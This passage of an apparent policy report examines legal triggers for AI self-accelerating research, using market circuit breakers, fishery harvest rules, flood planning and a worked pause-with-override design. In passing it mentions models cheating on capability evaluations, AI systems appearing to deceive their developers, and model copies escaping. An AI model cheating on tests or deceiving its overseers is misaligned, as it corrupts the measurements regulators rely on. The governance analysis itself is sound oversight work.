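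Suppose a law required a response once any model's time horizon passed 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below that threshold on its lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, and well above it on the other two. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a model at 11.3 hours needs about seven more months to reach 40. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about a year and a half of progress, so a company that could choose the scoring method could delay the required response by up to that long.

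The scoring method also affects developers' incentives. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more has a shorter measured time horizon, so its developer can stay below the threshold by not fixing the cheating. Counting cheating as success overstates what the model can do honestly, but it gives the developer a reason to stop the cheating. A legislature might therefore prefer to count it as success, even though the rule would then trigger too early and cause more false alarms.

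### Anthropic reads its own trigger

Anthropic's policy contains a trigger for self-acceleration. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The trigger is also met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without much help from AI, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the increase and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brought a 9-fold gain in effective computing power, a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain.

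Observers with much of the same evidence have disagreed about whether this has happened. Zinner (2026) compares their accounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, but according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they hadn't.

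METR's later estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The interval includes values on both sides of the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought her colleagues' report showed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

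Anthropic also revised the threshold as its models approached it. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, a week before the date that METR examined. It clarified that the trigger doesn't fire if AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows for other reasons. Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revision makes sense, because progress that isn't speeding up overall may never lead to runaway self-improvement. But no regulator should want the company it oversees to be able to redefine a trigger a few days before someone checks whether it has been met.

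Then, on November 10, Anthropic declared in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The declaration is evidence against the idea that companies always interpret a trigger in their own favor. But a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it hides bad news from investors, so securities law may have prompted the declaration more than the safety policy did.

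The consequences were modest. At this threshold the policy calls for ambitious security research, complete records of critical AI development work, systematic tests of the models' behavior, and published reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. Under its earlier pledge, Anthropic would have had to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. By Anthropic's own account, the event the pledge was meant to prepare for had arrived less than nine months after the company dropped the pledge.

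Anthropic did slow down voluntarily later that month, pausing the general release of new advanced models and delaying early training of its next one by six weeks (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but asks for legislation with speed limits to prevent full self-improvement. Such a law would also bind his competitors, which would remove the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own rule.

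### Who should read it?

The company has the best data and the strongest interest in the result. It can influence the measurement without falsifying anything, for instance by leaving out its unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A company could also compare its progress with an unusually fast earlier period, or attribute the speedup to new chips and staff.

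Outside evaluators have less reason to bias the result, but they see only what the company shows them. The public sees even less, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to avoid helping other developers. Unless Anthropic's oversight trust asks for a full outside review, the policy requires one only for heavily redacted reports on models that Anthropic itself has judged to be over the threshold. A company that wrongly judges its model to be under the threshold can therefore avoid the review that might correct the error.

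A regulator could demand the data by law, keep trade secrets confidential and punish false statements. It would need people who can interpret the evidence, and it would face the political pressures that make officials act late. It could limit the effect of those pressures by appointing an evaluator whose findings take effect automatically, and by fixing the scoring method and comparison period beforehand.

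A trigger has to rely on either early evidence or evidence that others can verify. One based on measured progress may fire late, as the capital triggers in banking did, because it reflects research that has already taken place. A trigger based on forecasts can fire in time, but outsiders can't check a forecast until it has proved right or wrong. Anthropic redacted its forecasts, among other material.

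### What a breakable rule still adds

An official with discretion who prefers to wait can do nothing, and people may never notice that there was a decision to make, but withdrawing a rule takes a public act. When Anthropic withdrew its pledge, it had to publish a new policy, explain it and answer critics who were still citing the change months later. If it had never made the pledge, its decision to keep training models after November 10 would have given those critics much less to point to.

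Making a rule harder to withdraw makes action somewhat more likely. Suppose officials with discretion would act half the time. In the other half, avoiding action is worth something between 0 and 100 to them, with every value equally likely. If the effort and criticism involved in withdrawing a rule amount to 30 on the same scale, they will keep it in 30% of those cases, and the chance of action rises from 50% to 65%. With the values from the earlier example, a law naming the remedy is then worth 39 and discretion 42. The law becomes the better choice only if the burden of withdrawing it exceeds 40. A rule that officials can withdraw can therefore be worth having, but a law that names the wrong remedy half the time must be hard to withdraw to do better than discretion, even when officials are rather timid.

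Nonbinding public targets can also get work done. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set a deadline of January 1, 2027 for a better internal method of finding ways around its safeguards, and finished it in October 2026. The method also protects Anthropic's products, so the target didn't test whether the company would give up an advantage to keep a commitment.

Breaking a rule has these political consequences only if people can see that it was broken. A company that reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours instead of 71 faces no political backlash, because officially the trigger hasn't been reached and there is nothing to withdraw. If legislators make withdrawal politically difficult but let the company do the measuring, they will push it to dispute the measurement instead.

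## Can a rule require action without naming the remedy?

Anthropic's pledge to pause depended on safeguards that the company couldn't yet define, and the EU delayed duties partly because the standards for meeting them were late. In other fields, rules work without settling such questions first. Stock exchanges halt trading without knowing what any share is worth. Fisheries regulators adjust catch limits without knowing exactly how fast a fish stock reproduces. London's flood planners have fixed when to choose the next barrier, but not which one to build.

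### Halts that buy time

A *circuit breaker* stops trading on a stock market after prices fall by a set amount. American exchanges introduced theirs in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6% in one day. Today, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, a broader index, falls 7% below the previous day's close, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The exchange only gives traders time to gather information and look for buyers, without judging what the right price is.

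In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the 7% threshold halted trading on four days within a week and a half. On March 16 the index crossed it one second after the market opened, before most of the shares had begun to trade. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts worked as intended and seem to have calmed the market without doing harm. Every share in the index traded again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices were less volatile afterwards. But the index fell further after each halt, and on March 16 it reached a low more than 12% below the previous close.

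It is hard to tell how much the halts helped. Exchanges and trading firms wrote the report about the exchanges' own rules, and prices might have steadied anyway. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and thinks the market would probably have been fine without them, Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that shares became more volatile just after trading resumed, but that investors also bought more of the hardest-hit shares.

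The exchanges needed decades to find workable thresholds. They first set the thresholds in points on the Dow Jones index. In 1988 the lower threshold was 250 points, which was a fall of 12%. By October 1997 they had raised it to 350 points, but the index had risen so much that this was a fall of only 4.5%. The circuit breaker stopped trading that month for the first time. When trading resumed, the index dropped another 200 points and reached the second threshold, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the lowest threshold at 10%. A crash of about 9% in May 2010 didn't reach it, so they lowered it to 7%.

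A fixed threshold for AI could become outdated in the same way, with less chance to correct it, because self-acceleration may not recur as market crashes do.

### When a nearby halt speeds up the fall

China introduced a circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A move of 5% in its main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) reports that on the first day, January 4, trading stopped shortly after one o'clock and prices plunged again as soon as it resumed. The market closed early that day, and on January 7 it closed within about half an hour of opening.

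The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Caixin's *New Stock Market 'Circuit Breakers' Last Just Four Days* (2016) calls it the shortest-lived trading rule in the history of China's markets. According to BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a bulletin from a Bank of Finland research institute, the regulator admitted that the breaker had made the market more volatile.

Economists call the likely cause the *magnet effect*. A halt prevents shareholders from selling until trading resumes, so investors who might need to sell hurry to do so beforehand, which pushes prices toward the threshold. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derive this effect from a model and find matching evidence in American trading data, where price swings and trading both increased as prices approached the threshold. Chen advises regulators to set thresholds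 well outside a market's normal movements. China's thresholds were well within that range, and BOFIT notes that its breaker would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer alone.

The evidence on circuit breakers is mixed. The American Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group saw no magnet effect in March 2020, because the index stopped falling at levels unrelated to the thresholds. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, show in a model that a well-calibrated halt can prevent a run caused by fear alone. In China, a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, which would have frightened investors even without the halts. Still, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers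 in China*, conclude that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed price adjustment.

An AI company that expected a limit on its automated research would also have a reason to hurry. It could start a large training run early, or assign more chips to its AI researchers while the law still allowed it. Legislators can reduce this incentive, though not eliminate it, by basing the limit on past use. Suppose the limit equals a company's average use over the 90 days before the trigger fires. A company that doubles its use nine days beforehand raises its limit by only 10%, but it still gains nine days of faster research.

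### Rules that adjust to results

Circuit breakers leave everything after the halt to the traders, but fisheries use rules that keep adjusting the catch limit as new stock estimates come in. Suppose a rule allows no fishing if the stock is below 20,000 tonnes, a catch of 20% of the stock if it is above 60,000 tonnes, and a share that rises steadily in between. If scientists estimate the stock at 40,000 tonnes, the fleet may catch 10% of it, or 4,000 tonnes. If the next estimate is 30,000 tonnes, the limit falls to 5%, or 1,500 tonnes, even if nobody knows why the stock shrank.

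A rule like this can still fail, for example if the estimates are too high year after year, so scientists test it by simulation before anyone relies on it. IOTC (2021), the Indian Ocean tuna commission, fixes the data, the method of analysis and the harvest rule in advance and tests them together. Because scientists disagree about how real stocks behave, they build many simulated oceans for the test. ICCAT's *Specifications for MSE Trials for North Atlantic Albacore*, from the Atlantic tuna commission, describes these "operating models" as alternative hypotheses about the fishery. Pew Charitable Trusts (2019) explains that they should cover every plausible hypothesis, for instance about how many young fish join the stock.

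For Pacific bluefin tuna, ISC, a scientific committee for the North Pacific, describes the test as a loop:

1. The computer draws data from the simulated stock and adds realistic errors.
2. A simulated assessment estimates the size of the stock from those data.
3. The harvest rule turns the estimate into a catch limit.
4. The simulated fleet fishes, the stock changes, and the loop starts again.

After 23 simulated years, the scientists compare how well each rule met the managers' aims, without having to agree on which model is true. WCPFC, the commission for the western and central Pacific, says the tests let managers rule out procedures that perform badly. The managers choose among the rest by deciding how to trade off their aims, such as large catches against a low risk of collapse.

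Several commissions now use such rules. ICCAT adopted an interim rule for North Atlantic albacore in 2017 and a full procedure in 2021. It has since added procedures for bluefin tuna and swordfish. Its scientists check every year whether exceptional circumstances have arisen for albacore.

A similar rule for AI could adjust each company's allowance of computing power for automated research. Let p be the measured pace of progress divided by the target pace. Every quarter, the regulator divides the allowance by p. Suppose that a 1% change in the allowance changes the pace by β%, and that nobody knows β. The pace in the next quarter is then

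p^(1 − β).

If progress starts at twice the target pace and β is 1, one adjustment brings it to the target. If β is 0.5, the pace falls to 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09 times the target over three quarters. In this simple model, the rule reaches the target for any β between 0 and 2, so legislators can write the rule without knowing how strong the remedy is.

They do have to know that the remedy works at all. If β is 0, the rule halves the allowance every quarter without slowing progress. The rule also leaves the pace above the target if progress keeps speeding up. If the pace would otherwise rise by 20% a quarter and β is 0.5, the pace settles at 44% above the target. A feedback rule therefore handles uncertainty about how much of a remedy to apply much better than uncertainty about which remedy to use.

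Punt, Butterworth and colleagues (2014), in *Management strategy evaluation*, warn that simulation is only as useful as its models' representation of uncertainty, and that judging how plausible each simulated case is remains difficult. Fisheries scientists have long catch records to help them. Unlike tuna, AI companies could also change their behavior to evade a limit, by hiding research or relabeling it.

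### Fixing when to choose

The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, protects London from North Sea storm surges. Rising seas will eventually make it inadequate, but nobody knows how soon. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published by Britain's Environment Agency in 2012, describes several options, from improving the present barrier to building a new one, and leaves the choice open. Officials monitor the sea level and other indicators, and they move the decision dates if conditions change faster or slower than expected. Under the 2023 update, the government should choose an option by 2040 so that the chosen defence can be ready by 2070.

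Those 30 years are the *lead time*, the time a remedy takes to plan and build. The present barrier took about as long, from the 1953 flood that prompted it until it began working in 1982. Suppose the existing defenses can cope with another 60 cm of sea level rise. If the sea rises by 1 cm a year, it will rise 30 cm while a new barrier is planned and built, so the government can wait until only 30 cm of the margin remains. If the sea rises by 2 cm a year, it will rise the full 60 cm in that time, so the government must choose now.

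The same reasoning tells legislators where to set a trigger for AI. If a measure of capability doubles every d months and a remedy takes L months to put in place, the trigger must fire at or below this share of the dangerous level:

2^(−L/d).

With a lead time of six months and a doubling time of four months, the trigger must fire at 35% of the dangerous level. If acceleration cuts the doubling time to two months, it must fire at 12.5%, when many people will reasonably doubt that any danger exists.

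Preparation shortens the lead time. If the legal powers, staff and monitoring are ready and the remedy takes only one month, the trigger can be set as high as 84% of the dangerous level at the slower pace, or 71% at the faster one, and still leave time to act. By the time it is reached, officials will know more about both the danger and the remedies.

Officials can meet a deadline for choosing a remedy by choosing to do nothing, or they can miss it. London could probably survive a choice made a year late because the sea rises slowly, but a year's delay during self-acceleration could be much more dangerous.

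### Fixing who must meet

In *Idea*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2026) proposes a trigger for an international convention. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide whether an intelligence explosion had begun. The United States would promise in advance to respond to such a finding by pausing development of the most advanced AI for one month and holding the convention. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused and let others verify it.

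The rule sets the pause, when the delegates meet and who attends, but leaves the remedies to them. They would draft treaties on questions that current law barely covers, including limits on AI development, the ownership of resources in space, and the rights of digital beings. MacAskill argues that a definite threshold would make it easier for politicians to act, because it would turn a gradual process into a single event. The delegates would also know more than anyone does today, and more capable AI systems could help them deliberate.

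A month is very little time to negotiate treaties, but he expects the prospect of the convention to get people drafting years earlier, much as most of the work on a new constitution often happens before the constitutional convention meets. He also accepts that the plan helps mainly if the explosion takes months or a few years. If it took days, the delegates would arrive too late, and if it took decades, ordinary politics could cope.

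Admitting only countries that pause to the convention gives a rival a reason to stop, which a conditional rule needs in the prisoner's dilemma. But inspectors can't yet verify such a pause reliably, and the United States might ignore the treaties if its companies came out of the intelligence explosion far ahead. The convention also has no fallback if the delegates fail to agree within the month, so development would resume unless they extended the pause.

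### If-then commitments

AI companies built their safety policies around a related idea called the "if-then commitment." Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, the developer must either have risk mitigations Y in place or delay the model. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

In his main example, the dangerous capability is advice that gives a novice a substantial chance of building a weapon of mass destruction. The required mitigations are defined by results instead of methods. The model must reliably withhold this advice even from a determined user, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain a copy of the model. The developer can train the model to refuse, watch for suspicious requests, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge. Testers then try to break these defenses and judge whether the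 defenses are good enough. A developer that can't achieve the results must not release the model or even store it, so if nobody knows a remedy, the commitment requires the developer to stop.

This works only if someone can test for the result. Testers can try to extract weapons advice from a model, but no comparable test shows that an accelerating research program is safe. A commitment for self-acceleration could require results that are easier to check, such as the ability to stop all automated research within an hour, but passing that test would still leave much of the danger. Karnofsky himself warned in 2024 that if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be mature enough to contain them.

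Some people would apply such commitments retroactively. They ask what a cautious person would have committed to in 2020, such as pausing if AI systems appeared to deceive their developers. AI systems have since done things that look like deception. Nobody knows which mitigations would be adequate, so these people conclude that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on some and the companies implement them.

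This reverses the argument for discretion by making uncertainty about the remedy the reason to act. It also guards against the habit of raising a threshold whenever a model approaches it. But nobody made these promises in 2020, and it is easy to invent a past promise to fit a conclusion one already holds. People have also learned since then which behaviors do real damage. And if researchers never agree on the mitigations, the pause never ends, so the argument works only if a pause of unknown length is safer than continuing.

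### A threshold that leads to a discussion

The Institute for Progress asks for much less. Its Recommendation 6 calls on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's center for testing AI, to write guidelines for managing rapid improvements in AI. These would include risk thresholds for automated research. Crossing one would trigger "consideration" of pacing, which means shifting resources away from risky automated research. The guidelines would also explain how to move researchers and computing power without ruining the companies.

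IFP doesn't ask the government or the companies to commit to the guidelines, and says nobody needs to follow them exactly. It thinks their main value is in the planning itself. The guidelines would still include if-then commitments, under which a certain capability or level of risk triggers a decision about mitigations or release, but the trigger wouldn't determine what is decided.

The recommendation would shorten the lead time, since officials would already have a plan ready. It would do little against inaction bias, because an official could quickly consider a measure and reject it without telling anyone. American bank regulators, for example, often didn't follow up on their own watch list. A deadline and a duty to publish the decision would make the recommendation considerably stronger.

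### Is a pause a safe default?

Circuit breakers, the convention and if-then commitments all stop something while people work out what to do. Stopping share trading for 15 minutes does little harm because every trader in the market stops together. A pause in AI research is riskier, since it may bind only one country.

IFP estimates that the American lead is eight months. A one-month pause would reduce it to seven months if Chinese companies kept their pace. If Chinese progress had doubled in speed, the same eight-month lead would shrink to four months, and the pause would use up a quarter of that.

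A pause also delays benefits. If a treatment that would save 120,000 lives a year arrives a month late, 10,000 people die whom it would have saved. A month without automated AI research wouldn't delay every treatment by a month, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing systems, but some of the loss would be permanent.

Progress may also be faster after a pause, when companies use the chips and ideas they collected during it. Suppose a company that normally makes one unit of progress a month pauses for a month and then makes 1.5 units a month. Two months after the pause ends, it is where it would have been without one. Officials would gain a month, then face two months in which progress was 50% faster. The pause would help only if somebody used the month for something lasting, such as installing monitors or testing a remedy. Lifting the limit gradually would reduce the jump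 in speed.

But letting research continue isn't a safe default either. Officials can end a mistaken pause, but they can't make researchers forget how to build a more capable system, or reliably recover a copy that has escaped. This favors a short pause over none if the danger is plausible and the lead is comfortable, but not an open-ended pause, whose harms keep growing while officials learn less from each extra month. A milder default could let automated research continue but keep it from expanding.

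### A worked example

A *default with override* is an action that takes effect automatically unless a named authority cancels it by a set procedure. The closure rule for American banks comes close to this, since documented reasons can override it. The illustrative design below applies the idea to AI self-acceleration, and all its numbers are invented.

1. An independent body with legal access to the companies' records certifies that the trigger has been met. The trigger is that a company has made progress at twice its earlier rate for three months and that AI systems do most of its research. The law fixes the scoring method and the comparison period, because companies and evaluators have disagreed about such readings. The body takes no view on the remedy.
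2. A limit takes effect the same day and lasts for 30 days. No large AI company in the country may use more computing power for AI-run research than its average over the previous 90 days, or put a more capable model to work on that research. Companies may go on serving customers and may use any part of their allowance for safety research.
3. Within those 30 days, the secretary of commerce must choose a measure from a prepared list, or override the limit and publish the reasons. The list gives each measure a minimum strength, since a required minimum usually corrects a mild bias toward inaction. It also allows the secretary to extend the temporary limit.
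4. If the secretary does neither, the limit continues for another 30 days and then lapses. Any measure from the list lapses after 90 days unless the body certifies the acceleration again and the secretary renews the measure.

The limit is extended automatically once because a secretary who preferred to do nothing could otherwise wait for it to expire. The final expiry protects companies from an emergency that never ends, which is the Cato Institute's concern about state governors. The renewals also let the secretary adjust how strict the limit is based on the results, as in a fishery.

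The limit would slow the feedback loop without stopping it, because existing models could still find ways to do more research with the same chips. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient every year, they would gain about 10% in efficiency in one month. A fast-growing company would also have to cut back. If its use had doubled steadily over the 90 days, the average would be 72% of its current level.

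### A false alarm

Suppose the body certifies an acceleration, and its staff discover on day 10 that most of the extra progress came from one large chip purchase. The secretary overrides the limit on day 12 and publishes the staff's analysis. Companies have lost 12 days of expansion, and the body knows to correct for such purchases next time.

The override matters because, when officials' bias is small, even a few false alarms can make a strict duty to act worthless. With an override, the rule's value depends on how officials use it. In the earlier example with a harmful wrong remedy, officials who acted could expect to do 68 units of good. Suppose that the temporary limit does 5 units of harm at each alarm, and that the duty to publish reasons raises the chance of action in a real emergency from 50% to 75%. That increase adds an expected 0.25 × 68 = 17 units of good per real emergency, so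 the rule is worth having if at least about 29% of alarms (5 ÷ 17) are real.

If officials override so freely that the chance of action rises only to 55%, the gain is 3.4 units. Even if every alarm is real, that is less than the loss from the limit, unless the month itself does some good. Officials therefore need to be able to override false alarms easily but find it embarrassing to override real ones. The law could require them to answer the body's findings in their published reasons, and give the body a right of reply.

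### A real acceleration with an unknown remedy

Now suppose the acceleration is real and capability has begun to double every two months. In 30 days, capability would grow by a factor of 1.41 without a limit, or by a factor of 1.19 if the limit restored the earlier doubling time of four months.

Thirty days is too short to find the right remedy by trial, since even a three-month trial of a cap may show only a small difference. The secretary has to rely on earlier trials or guess. In the earlier example, where the wrong remedy does harm, a blind guess between the two remedies is still worth 20 units on average. With five equally likely remedies and the same payoffs, a blind guess is right only a fifth of the time and does 28 units of harm on average.

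In the second case, the secretary would do better to extend the temporary limit and use the 90 days for a trial. The design makes someone responsible for learning about the remedies by a deadline, without forcing anyone to pick a permanent one in ignorance. If the secretary learns nothing from the trial, they will face the same choice 90 days later, with a smaller lead.

The design is weakest against a government that already opposes compulsory limits, as the American administration did in 2026. Such a government could override the limit on the first day and cite the race with China. The rule would still have produced a certified finding and a published reason for the override, which courts, voters and the legislature could use, but the research would continue. Legislators could make the override harder, for instance by requiring the legislature to approve it within a week, but they would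 lose some of the protection against false alarms.

### A rival who does not stop

If a Chinese company continued at full speed, an eight-month lead would shrink by at most one month during the first limit, and by less in practice because American research would continue at its existing scale. A measure that lasted another 90 days could shrink the lead by up to three more months, so half of it might be gone before the first renewal.

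The secretary therefore needs options that don't slow research much, such as better protection against the theft of models, or moving computing power into defenses against AI attacks. The secretary could also offer to renew the limit only if China adopted a similar one that inspectors could check. The expiry date makes the offer more believable, because the limit will end unless China responds. China might still refuse, or agree and cheat.

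If the American lead were only two months, the first limit and its automatic extension could use up most of it. The legislature might then prefer a default that left the speed of research alone and required only stronger security and daily reports to the independent body. A secretary might be right to override the 30-day limit because the lead was so small.
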